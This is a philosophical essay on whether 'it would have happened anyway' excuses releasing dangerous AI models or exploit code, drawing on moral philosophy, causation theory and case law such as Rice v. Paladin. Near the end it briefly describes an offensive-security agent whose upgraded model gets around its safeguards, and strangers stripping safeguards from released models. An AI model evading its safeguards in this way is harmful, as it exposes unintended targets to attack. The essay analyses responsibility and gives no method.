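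But Parfit also held that blame depends on what people have reason to believe when they act, which is a better reason to condemn the gunmen. Neither can be sure the other will hit the target, so each shot makes the victim's death more likely. Releases are similar, because a developer can rarely be certain that a rival will publish, and if there is any doubt, releasing adds to the expected harm. *Reasons and Persons* warns more generally that when the stakes are very high, people shouldn't ignore even tiny chances, as a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

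### Why tiny contributions are a different problem

"It makes no difference" can also mean that one person's contribution is too small to notice. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people and each steal one person's lunch. Before the next raid, they begin to have moral doubts. They find that each plate holds a hundred baked beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers still lose their whole lunch, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

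The villagers have lost 10,000 beans, as many as before, and each bandit has eaten a hundred. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts. Under what he calls the principle of divisibility, if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act accounts for a hundredth of it. He doesn't apply the principle to outcomes with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins.

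In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that consequentialists can also account for harms that occur only once enough people act. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farmers raise and kill, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold since his last order therefore adds 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, on average. Kagan also denied that a large harm can consist entirely of steps that make nobody worse off.

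Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a neat proof that something is wrong with the bandits' reasoning. He imagines a thousand people who each decide whether to raise a hand. The number of raised hands sets the power of a machine, from level 0, which the victim doesn't feel, to level 1,000, which is horrible. The victim can't tell any two neighbouring levels apart. Someone might argue that raising a hand is therefore permissible, using two premises:

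- No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- If only one person's welfare is at stake, an act is permissible when it is guaranteed not to leave that person worse off.

Suppose the victim faces a lottery with a thousand equally likely tickets, numbered with levels 0 to 999. Somebody raises the level on every ticket by one, so the tickets now run from 1 to 1,000. Whichever ticket comes up, the victim gets a level only one step higher than before, so the two premises imply that the change is permissible. But the chances of levels 1 to 999 are the same as before, and the only difference is that a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling nothing has become a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort. That is clearly worse for the victim, and nobody may impose it for no reason. So at least one of the premises is false.

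These arguments are relevant to people who each make a small improvement to a dangerous open-source tool, but they don't address replaceability. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps one more bean. If a spare bandit is waiting to take his place, the villagers keep no extra beans, and dividing the harm into hundredths doesn't change that. Elga's proof doesn't help either, because it depends on many small steps adding up to a large one, and a truly replaceable releaser leaves people exactly where they would have been.

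Someone could use Elga's second premise to defend such a releaser only if the releaser could guarantee that the victim would be no worse off whatever else happened, including if the rival changed its mind. Almost no releaser can guarantee that.

### The best case for counting replaceability

The philosopher MacAskill defends giving weight to what a replacement would have done. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity. If she would save ten lives a week and the person hired in her place would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. She could instead take a lucrative job and give most of her pay to good charities. Someone else would take that job if she didn't, but probably wouldn't give the money away.

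He then supposes that the lucrative job is with a petrochemical company. If Sophie refuses it, another engineer will take it and cause at least as much pollution. MacAskill argues that if the people most at risk from climate change understood this, they would want Sophie to take the job, because her donations might help them and her work would leave them no worse off. He compares this to Jim's original choice. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews.

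MacAskill puts several limits on this argument. He asks which career does most for others, not which careers are permissible or required. He doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He grants that George has a strong reason to refuse if weapons work would violate his deepest commitments. But MacAskill doesn't think integrity always rules out working for an organisation one opposes. Friedrich Engels, for example, worked for a capitalist firm he hated so that he could support Karl Marx.

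The most demanding condition is that nobody should end up worse off. MacAskill admits that taking a job often changes who gets hurt, even if the total harm stays the same. A financial trader, for example, will make different trades from the person who would otherwise have had the job. He thinks taking the job can still be the better choice if the harm is only a side effect and either the trader does less harm than that person would have done, or her donations do far more good than the harm she causes.

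Releases usually change who gets hurt as well. If attackers get a model in March instead of April, or get one that is better at one kind of fraud than another, they will probably choose different targets. A release can therefore leave the yearly number of victims unchanged and still harm some people who would otherwise have been safe. An unchanged total isn't enough to meet MacAskill's condition.

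Releasers also find it harder than Sophie does to point to a benefit. Her case works because someone else would have caused the pollution but wouldn't have made the donations. A company that expects a rival to publish an equal model on the same terms can't claim credit for the good that users do with its own, because researchers could have done the same good with the rival's model, just as criminals could have done the same harm. Companies that call the harms of a release inevitable and its benefits their own contribution need to explain the difference. Otherwise, the main consideration left in favour of the release is the company's own gain.

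### A release that truly changes nothing

Consequentialists have to accept that if a release really changes nothing, the harm that follows doesn't make it wrong. They can still criticise a releaser who never checked whether this was so, like the official in *Ignorance*. Glover also worried about the effects of everyone accepting the consequentialist view, since most people aren't subtle thinkers and tend to favour themselves. His answer was that a moral view can consistently imply that its followers should keep parts of it secret. Companies that publicly defend themselves with "it would have happened anyway" are spreading the idea to the people most likely to misuse it.

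Non-consequentialists can call the release wrong, but they have to explain why without claiming that it left anyone worse off. A bad intention would make it wrong, but most releasers don't have one. Exploitation and integrity explain the wrong in some cases. Jim's choices suggest a more general answer: giving strangers the means to do serious harm is normally wrong without a good reason. If the harm is certain to happen anyway, a weaker reason may be enough, but the releaser still needs one. A company that gains only a week of publicity is uncomfortably similar to Jim with his jellybeans, although it doesn't mean to hurt anyone.

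A releaser has the best defence if it waits until a rival has published an equal model and would otherwise have held back. Even under Parfit's original principle, the releaser isn't part of the group that did the harm, because people would have escaped that harm if the rival alone had acted differently. But people who say "it was coming anyway" are usually talking about a rival that hasn't published yet.

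## Responsibility for a harm that one releaser alone could not prevent

A company might admit that it should never have published a dangerous file but still deny responsibility for the attacks people carried out with it, because the attacks would have happened anyway. This version of step 4, which concerns blame for outcomes, is easier to defend than the claim that the release wasn't wrong. People often separate blame for an act from blame for an outcome. If a man shoots at his enemy and misses just as a stranger's bullet kills her, he deserves blame for trying to kill her but not for her death.

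### The principle of possible prevention

In "Ability and Responsibility" (1978), Peter van Inwagen argued that a person is morally responsible for a state of affairs only if he could have prevented it, which is close to this version of step 4. A state of affairs here is a fact that could have come about in several ways, such as the fact that criminals have stolen a hospital's records. Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, calls van Inwagen's claim the principle of possible prevention.

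Van Inwagen supports the principle with the case of a man who has to take medicine upriver to a village with the plague. He gets drunk and misses the only boat. Soon after leaving, the boat hits a rock and sinks, and hundreds of villagers die whom the medicine would have saved. Van Inwagen thinks the man isn't responsible for the villagers not getting the medicine, and Fischer, who rejects the principle, agrees about this case. The man still deserves blame for getting drunk.

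A releaser would like to be in the same position, but the principle excuses fewer people than step 4 does. Van Inwagen's 1997 version requires only that the person was once able to act in a way that would have prevented the harm. Suppose a laboratory's own demonstration attracted the rival who is now ready to publish. It may be too late to prevent the harm by the time the laboratory decides whether to release its files, but the principle doesn't excuse the laboratory if it could have done so earlier by keeping the demonstration quiet.

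### Assassins and missiles

The best-known attack on this way of thinking is *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969), which argues against a related principle, that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to do something. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will step in with a threat, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain. But Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

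Frankfurt argues that Black had nothing to do with why Jones acted, so Jones can't use him as an excuse. On his view, a person escapes responsibility if he acted *only because* he could not do otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about whether such stories work. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that these stories shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires an alternative.

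A company that releases a capability has more freedom than Jones. Nobody was going to make its staff upload the file, so it could have held back, though it couldn't have stopped the capability from coming out. Its excuse therefore depends on van Inwagen's principle about outcomes. But Frankfurt's explanation is still relevant, since a company that published to win customers can't say it did so because of its rival's plans.

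*The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) extended the challenge from acts to outcomes. In its main example, Sam decides to murder the mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him go through with it if he wavered. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering. Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible for the shooting and for the fact that the mayor is dead, although he could not have prevented that fact.

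*The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley, 1992) sets out van Inwagen's reply, which distinguishes a particular event from the general fact it brings about. Van Inwagen holds that a particular event could not have had different causes, so if Jack's device had made Sam shoot, that would have been a different killing. Sam could therefore have prevented the killing that took place and can be responsible for it. But he isn't responsible for the general fact that somebody killed the mayor, because he could not have prevented that.

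This reply is of limited use to a releaser. If criminals use a company's file to attack a hospital in March, that attack is a particular event, which the company could have prevented by not publishing the file, even if another attack would have followed in April with a rival's file. So van Inwagen's view allows the company to be responsible for the March attack. It excuses the company only from responsibility for the general fact that criminals attacked hospitals that year.

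Fischer thinks that Sam is responsible for the general fact too. He changes the story so that Sam and Jack, like Parfit's two gunmen, fire fatal shots at the same moment. If being unable to prevent the mayor's death excused Sam, it would also excuse Jack, and nobody would be responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, although two people murdered him. Fischer concludes that each is fully but not solely responsible. And if Sam is responsible when a second gunman also fires, he is surely responsible when the second man only stands ready. Fischer's argument therefore also applies to the stand-by rival, a case that Parfit's appeal to sets of acts could not handle.

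Fischer admits he has no conclusive argument. Someone could accept that nobody is responsible for the general fact but still hold both men responsible for the particular killing, which sounds less absurd. The choice between these views makes little practical difference to a releaser, which can be blamed for what happened under either one.

Fischer also explains well why the principle is tempting. People easily confuse the fact that the mayor is dead with the fact that he was bound to die because Jack would have made sure of it. Sam is responsible for the first fact but not the second. Similarly, a company may be responsible for the fact that a capability is out, even if it isn't responsible for the fact that the capability was bound to come out.

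Some people who can't prevent a harm aren't responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza describe Joan, who sees that Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it to a less crowded part of the city but can't make it miss. If she deflects it, she is responsible for which part of the city it hits, but not for the fact that it hits Washington.

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish Joan from Sam by asking whether the harm would have occurred if the person had acted differently and everything else had happened as it did. They assume that any backup that wasn't triggered would have stayed inactive. If Sam doesn't shoot and Jack's device stays off, the mayor lives. But Elizabeth's missile is already in the air, so it hits Washington whatever Joan does. By this test, a company that publishes while its rival is only preparing to publish is like Sam, while one that publishes after the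 rival's file has spread everywhere is more like Joan.

The test fails for the two gunmen because the other bullet was actually fired. Fischer and Ravizza suggest ignoring the other man's bullet when judging each gunman, but they don't work out how. They also make an exception for someone who brings about a harm solely because he believes he can't prevent it. Few releasers would qualify, since most also publish for other reasons, such as winning customers.

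More recently, van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, argued for a requirement that is much easier to meet, which is that the person must at some point have been able to act differently. If something is a person's fault, he reasons, there is something the person should have done and didn't, and it makes sense to tell people what they should do only if they are able to do it. In his example, Henry promises to feed a cat but goes to stay with the president, and the cat starves. If a neurosurgeon would have forced Henry to go anyway, it never made sense to tell him to stay at home. A company that could have kept its file private has no such excuse, because it could have followed advice not to publish.

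### Two labs and the but-for test

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the person who acted caused the harm, which a releaser may also deny. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. The test works well in most cases, but not when there is a second potential cause.

Suppose labs A and B have each written code that can shut down a hospital's computers. In a case of preemption, lab A publishes its code in the morning and criminals use it that evening. Lab B had planned to publish its own code at noon but cancels after seeing lab A's release. If lab A had held back, the criminals would have used lab B's code that evening instead. Lab A's release therefore fails the but-for test, and lab B released nothing. By that test, neither lab caused the attack, even though the criminals used lab A's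 code.

In a case of overdetermination, both labs publish, and the criminals run both programs at once. Either program alone would have been enough to shut the hospital down, so each lab's release fails the test because of the other's.

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better test in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright refined it in "Causation in Tort Law" (1985). Under Wright's version, an act is a cause of a harm if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the harm. That set would not have been enough without the act, though other sets may also have been sufficient.

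When both labs publish, one such set consists of lab A's public code, the flaw in the hospital's software, and criminals willing and able to exploit it. These conditions are enough for the attack without lab B's code. The flaw and the criminals alone aren't enough, so lab A's release is a cause. By the same reasoning, lab B's release is also a cause.

When only lab A publishes, its set is the same, so its release is still a cause. A set for lab B would have to include lab B's code being public, which never happened, so its readiness to publish is not a cause of the attack. This seems right, and it is where the but-for test goes wrong. The but-for test removes lab A's release and then assumes that lab B would have published instead, whereas Wright's test uses only what actually happened.

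The test also works for small contributions. If seven factories each put one unit of poison into a river and five units are enough to kill the fish, no factory's poison is necessary or enough by itself. But each factory's unit is a necessary part of a set of five, so each factory is a cause.

Wright's test is harder to defend when lab B publishes a day late, after the attack has happened. Lab B's code is then public, and together with the flaw and the willing criminals it may look like a sufficient set for that attack. Wright answers that the whole process leading from a cause to its effect must have taken place, and nobody used lab B's code in this attack. Critics reply that anyone who can tell which processes took place already knows what caused what. They have a point, though in practice investigators can often find out whose code the criminals ran.

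Being a cause in this sense is also not enough to make someone blameworthy. The programmer who wrote the flawed software is a cause of the attack too, and so are the criminals. The criminals' free choice to attack raises further questions about how responsible the labs are.

### Two workers who keep reading

A releaser that could show it did not cause the harm might still be responsible for it, according to *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004). Sartorio imagines a chemical leak that will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine controls the other button and jams, so the remaining worker could not have prevented the explosion even by pressing hers.

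Sartorio's argument has three premises:

1. Each worker in the first version is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise two wrongs would cancel each other out, although the explosion happened precisely because both people behaved badly.
2. When the machine jams, the worker's failure to press her button doesn't cause the explosion. If it did, almost any omission would count as a cause of almost anything that followed.
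3. Whether a person or a machine controls the other button can't change what the worker's own failure causes.

It follows that neither worker's failure caused the explosion in the first version, yet both workers are responsible for it. Sartorio thinks the cause was their failure to press both buttons together, and that each worker is responsible for that joint failure. She concludes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, which need not be their own act.

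A similar case could arise if two companies put the same dangerous model on their own servers. Criminals will use whichever one is available, so the companies can stop an attack only if both shut their models down. Neither does, and afterwards each points out that shutting down alone would have been useless. On Sartorio's view, both are responsible for the attack. If a power failure had locked the second company's engineers out of their system, the first company would be responsible only for not trying to stop the attack.

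Premise 2 is the easiest to reject. Under the sufficient-set test, each worker's failure is a cause because, given the leak, one unpressed button was enough for the explosion. Sartorio recognises that, on theories of this kind, the failure is a cause even when the machine jams. Someone who prefers such a theory can agree that both workers are responsible and add that both caused the explosion. Either way, the two companies are responsible, and neither can use the other's bad conduct as an excuse.

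### Dividing 100 units of harm

Suppose labs A and B both release a dangerous capability. Either release alone would cause 100 units of harm, and the two together also cause 100. Without lab A's release the harm would still have been 100, so lab A's counterfactual contribution is 100 − 100 = 0. Lab B's contribution is also 0. The contributions add up to 0, although 100 units of harm occurred, so they can't be shares of that harm.

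The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method in 1953 for dividing a total among people who produce it together. If the labs release one after the other, a lab's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total, averaged over every possible order. If lab A goes first, it adds 100 and lab B adds 0. If lab B goes first, the figures are reversed. Each lab therefore gets (100 + 0) ÷ 2, or 50, and the two values add up to 100.

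The same method works when the releases aren't equal. Take the earlier example, where misuse of a public model causes 100 units of harm a year for five years, and suppose that one company publishes now and its rival publishes an equally capable model six months later. The company's release alone would cause 500 units of harm, the rival's alone 450, and the two together 500. The company's Shapley value is (500 + 50) ÷ 2, or 275, and the rival's is (450 + 0) ÷ 2, or 225. But the company's counterfactual contribution is 50, and the rival's is 0.

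A company that is certain of its rival's plans and wants to know how much harm it can prevent by holding back should use 50. A court or regulator that wants both companies to pay into a compensation fund could reasonably start from 275 and 225. A releaser that quotes 50 as its share of the damage is misusing the figure.

"Responsibility and Blame" (2004), by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, instead treats responsibility as a matter of degree. It defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6 to 5, before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, no changes are needed, and each of the six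 supporters has a degree of 1.

These degrees are not shares, since six voters can each have a degree of 1. The Shapley value divides the credit, giving each supporter 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second.

When both labs release, lab A's release would become decisive if lab B had not released. That is one change, so lab A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is lab B's. The figures are very different if lab B was only ready to release.

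| Measure | Both labs release | Lab A releases and lab B only stands ready |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | 0 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value, counting actual releases | 50 each | 100 for lab A, 0 for lab B |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 for lab A, 0 for lab B |

Lab A's degree of responsibility rises to 1 because lab B did not publish. With that fact held fixed, lab A's release is decisive without any other change. Lab B's readiness isn't a cause, so its degree is 0. On this measure, a releaser is more responsible if its rival was only ready to release than if the rival also released, which is the opposite of what the inevitability argument implies.

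This result depends on describing the case properly. If the model leaves out whether lab B published and treats readiness to release as a release, both labs get 1/2. The Shapley value has the same weakness. Someone who counts willingness to release instead of actual releases will give each lab 50, which assigns lab B half the harm for a release it never made.

These measures only divide up causal credit, so none of them settles who deserves blame. A lab that took every precaution and a reckless one get the same numbers if their releases had the same effects. The numbers also shrink as more labs publish equivalent code. If ten do, each has a Shapley value of 10 and a degree of 1/10. A lab could therefore reduce its own figures by persuading others to publish, although recruiting accomplices normally makes a person more blameworthy.

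Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what someone believed beforehand. If lab A thinks there is an 80% chance that lab B will publish at the same time and a 20% chance that it won't publish, lab A's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. This is closer to the ordinary idea of blame, but it leaves out why lab A published and whether it had a good reason to. A lab that carelessly overestimates the chance that its rivals will publish will also get a lower score than it deserves.

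### How people judge someone replaceable

People may assign replaceable agents less responsibility than these calculations imply. In *If Not Me, Then Who?* (2024), the psychologists Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg proposed that when people decide how responsible someone is for an outcome, they imagine another person in that role and consider how likely it is that the outcome would have been different. If so, the harder someone is to replace, the more responsible people will hold them.

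Wu and Gerstenberg tested this in three experiments with increasingly complicated scenarios, varying how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. Their model matched participants' judgements well, and better than models based only on what actually happened. So a releaser's defence that somebody else would have done it probably gets its appeal from an ordinary habit of judging people by comparing them with their replacements.

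Step 4 doesn't follow from people's habit of holding a replaceable person less responsible. They still hold him partly responsible, and they may be wrong to reduce his responsibility at all. The experimenters also controlled who could have replaced whom, whereas the public usually hears about a company's rivals from the company itself.

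## When someone else commits the harm

Releasers often have a second defence: they didn't commit the crime. A company may accept that its file helped criminals attack a hospital and still say that the criminals alone are responsible, because they chose to attack. This defence doesn't depend on rivals or inevitability, so a releaser can use it even if steps 1 to 3 are false.

### The free act of another person

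The legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who developed the sufficient-set test, also gave the classic account of why a later choice matters. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought the stranger caused the forest fire and the man with the cigarette didn't, although there would have been no fire without him. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames, they would have said the man with the cigarette caused the forest fire.

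Lawyers call someone whose act comes between another person's conduct and the harm an intervening agent. On Hart and Honoré's view, the act breaks the causal link if the agent acts freely, knows what he is doing and means to bring about the harm. Someone who downloads attack code and uses it against a hospital therefore breaks the link, but a small child who finds a loaded gun and fires it doesn't, because he doesn't understand what he is doing.

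Honoré thought human choices should be treated differently from natural events such as a breeze, because people would lose their sense of who they are if they couldn't call some outcomes their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates this with a student who passes an exam. If everyone who made her success possible were equally responsible for it, she would have to share the credit with her parents, her teachers and her doctor. By the same reasoning, criminals bear most of the responsibility for their crimes, even when other people made those crimes possible.

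Critics reply that a judge who says the causal link has broken is really deciding who should bear a loss, and should do so openly. This is a fair point about compensation. An attacker may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so often either the releaser pays or the victims get nothing. The point is weaker when applied to blame, because an attacker's poverty doesn't make anyone else more blameworthy.

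### When misuse is the danger to guard against

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief came in and stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the English Court of Appeal held that the decorator still had to pay. Leaving the door unlocked was careless precisely because a thief might come in.

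This is the main exception to the doctrine. It limits responsibility to harms "within the risk", meaning the kind of harm that made the act careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wrongfully blocks a footpath, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws her in, it seems natural to hold the passer-by responsible instead, because the risk of attack isn't what made it wrong to block the path.

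It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the risk, since someone could call both accidents "ending up in the canal". English judges have often described it narrowly. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove off in it and killed a woman. The company didn't have to pay, although theft was an obvious danger and thieves often drive badly.

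The exception clearly applies to a researcher who posts working attack code for an unpatched flaw. The possibility that criminals will use the code is the main reason not to post it, so she can't cite their free choice as a defence. AI developers are in a similar position with the dangers they test for. OpenAI studied how attackers might misuse gpt-oss for hacking and biology, so it could hardly treat such misuse as unforeseeable.

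However, the exception only removes a defence. The victims still have to show that the release was careless. Unlike the decorator, who had no good reason to leave the door unlocked, a developer that tested its model thoroughly and had good reasons to publish may not have been careless.

### Complicity with strangers

A helper can be complicit in a crime even when the criminal is mainly responsible for it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin judge how much blame a helper deserves by the seriousness of the crime, what the helper knew, how much the help contributed, how close it was to the crime and whether the helper shared the criminal's purpose. The help needn't have been essential, as long as it might have been. Sharing the criminal's purpose adds to the blame but isn't required for complicity.

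Lepora, who had worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin discuss the camps that sheltered refugees from Rwanda in 1994. Militias that had carried out the genocide took control of the camps and diverted some of the aid. Aid workers knew this but wanted to keep the refugees alive. Lepora and Goodin argue that such workers can be complicit to some degree even if staying was the right decision, because complicity counts morally against an action but a good enough reason can outweigh it.

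Their factors give very different results for three ways of passing on a capability.

| Factor | Selling attack code to a known gang | Posting the same code publicly | Publishing a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The seller knows who will misuse it | The releaser can be almost sure that someone will | The releaser can be almost sure that someone will, but often not how |
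| Size of contribution | Large | Large for attackers who couldn't write the code | Anything from trivial to decisive |
| Closeness to the crime | The gang only has to run the code | An attacker only has to find the code and run it | An attacker may have to alter the model and plan the attack |
| Shared purpose | The seller profits from the crime and may share its aim | Usually none | Usually none |

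Knowledge is the hardest factor to apply to unknown people. Suppose a million people download a company's model, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of wanting to commit a serious crime with it. Any particular user is almost certainly harmless, but the company should expect about ten would-be criminals among its users. The chance that there are none is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. The company can therefore be almost certain that it is equipping would-be criminals, even though it can't identify them.

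A company that sells millions of kitchen knives can be certain that some will be used in stabbings, but few people would call it complicit. Releasing a working exploit differs mostly in how much it contributes to the harm. An attacker can easily find another knife, whereas the exploit may be the only way an unskilled criminal could attack a hospital. If a rival would soon have supplied the same exploit, the contribution looks smaller, but only to the extent that this prediction is reliable.

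Closeness matters partly because each remaining step gives somebody else a chance to prevent the crime. A person who gets advice on making a virus still has to obtain materials, and a company that screens DNA orders may stop him. An exploit that runs as soon as someone downloads it leaves far fewer chances to prevent the harm.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility mainly on purpose. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz holds each crew member accountable anyway, because each intended to do his part in the joint attack. His principle would also hold volunteers accountable if they each added a small piece to a tool for attacking hospitals.

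Kutz's principle wouldn't apply to a company that publishes a general-purpose model and hopes nobody misuses it, since the company isn't trying to take part in anyone's attack. It does apply to the company's own staff. An engineer who prepares the weights for upload is taking part in the release, and if the release is reckless, she can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have done the work.

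### A manual for murder

American judges had to decide how much a publisher's purpose matters when it supplies instructions to strangers. In March 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to inherit $2 million that Trevor had received in compensation for a paralysing injury. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

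Paladin wanted the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds without a trial, and for that purpose it conceded almost everything else. It agreed that Perry had followed the book and that the book had helped him. It also agreed that it had marketed the book to criminals, and that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use it to plan and carry out murders for hire. That left the question of whether the US First Amendment's protection of free speech was a complete defence, and the trial judge decided that it was.

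In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Judge Luttig (1997) wrote for a unanimous appeal court that the First Amendment protects people who argue in general terms for breaking the law, but not a publisher who intentionally gives detailed practical help with a crime. It made no difference that Paladin had never met Perry, the murderer who followed its instructions. Luttig cited earlier cases about people who had sold drug-making instructions by post and software for recording illegal bets. Those sellers couldn't use their wide audience as a defence either.

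Luttig's reasoning is also relevant to the claim that a criminal could have learned the same thing elsewhere. He thought a jury could conclude that the book had helped Perry because Perry's methods matched it so closely. He reached that view without finding that Perry had no other way to learn them.

However, the decision only allowed the case to go to trial and didn't find Paladin liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal the following April, as the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports, and the parties settled in 1999, so no jury decided the case.

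Paladin's intention also made the case unusual. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher who merely knows or could foresee that someone will misuse its information. He also reassured broadcasters that they wouldn't be liable whenever a viewer copied a crime from a film (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). Unlike a viewer who misuses a film, Perry used the manual exactly as Paladin intended.

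Paladin had tried to avoid this by saying that when it conceded it "intended" criminal use, it meant only that it knew criminals would be among its readers. Luttig wouldn't let it change the agreed facts, and added that a jury could infer a criminal purpose anyway from the book's description of itself as "an instruction book on murder".

An AI company that publishes a general-purpose model is in roughly the position Paladin claimed to be in. It knows that some users will be criminals but doesn't aim to help them. Courts haven't settled whether to treat model weights as speech. If they do, such a company has a reasonable defence under *Rice*, but the case would do little to protect someone who tunes a model for fraud and advertises it to fraudsters.

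Legal opinion is also divided on the role of purpose. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) points out that the Supreme Court has sometimes said speech can't lose its protection because of the speaker's purpose. In a 2007 case, Chief Justice John Roberts called a speaker's motivation "entirely irrelevant to the question of constitutional protection". The US Department of Justice's 1997 report on bomb-making information distinguished publishing in order to help criminals from giving information to a particular person while knowing that he plans a crime. A public release with no criminal purpose fits neither case, because the releaser knows that criminals might use the information but doesn't know of any particular person who plans to.

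Law is good evidence about responsibility, since judges have had to apply these distinctions to real cases. It doesn't settle the question, because courts also have reasons to limit liability that are unrelated to blame. Luttig, for example, worried about deterring publishers from innocent and useful speech. A company could therefore owe nothing under *Rice* and still deserve blame for a reckless release.

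### What developers ought to foresee

Moral responsibility requires much less than a criminal purpose, according to Trusilo and Danks (2024). In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, they argue that AI developers bear *prima facie* responsibility (responsibility that holds unless something removes it) for any use they could reasonably have foreseen. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But a man isn't to blame for breathing if an evil inventor has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever the man takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds.

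Trusilo and Danks write mainly about civilian AI that people use in conflicts. In one of their cases, the defence company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open-source language model from EleutherAI, which had apparently not designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks reject the argument, which a developer might make, that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They say AI is different because people can use it to improve so many other technologies, and that developers know this.

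That makes misuse easier to foresee in general but not in detail. A developer who knows only that somebody will use a model in some war knows very little about what to change. Trusilo and Danks don't define "reasonably foreseeable" precisely, and the broader the description of the misuse, the more developers the standard will cover. The standard works best for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to build exploits.

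They also allow developers to reduce or remove their responsibility by taking precautions. A developer can test how much a model helps amateurs compared with experts, put hidden marks in the weights so investigators can trace a misused model, and monitor what users do. A company that publishes its weights can test as thoroughly as any other. But the marks help only if investigators obtain the misused copy, and the company can't monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. By this standard, an open-weight developer will usually have more responsibility left after taking every available precaution than one that keeps its model on its own servers.

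Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, consider a view that spreads responsibility even further, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls distributed moral responsibility. It holds that when many people's individually harmless acts combine to cause harm, everyone who contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though there can be reasons to make exceptions. On this view, the criminal who runs a hacking agent is responsible for the attack, and so are the people who built the agent and the model behind it.

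Happe and his co-authors doubt that such responsibility always brings blame, because a toolmaker may be unable to foresee or prevent the harm. They imagine a careful developer who builds an agent for testing computer security and gives it the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong systems. A user later replaces the agent's model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. The developer contributed to what happens next, but Happe and his co-authors think it would be unfair to judge her by knowledge she couldn't have had.

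This seems right for the first developer it happens to. It is a weaker excuse in 2026, because the same paper reports that one such agent's success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. Anyone who publishes an agent now can foresee that users will put a stronger model in it, even if nobody knows which safeguard will fail first.

### When a stranger alters the model

After a developer releases an open-weight model, one stranger may remove its safeguards and post the altered version, and another may use that version to commit a crime.

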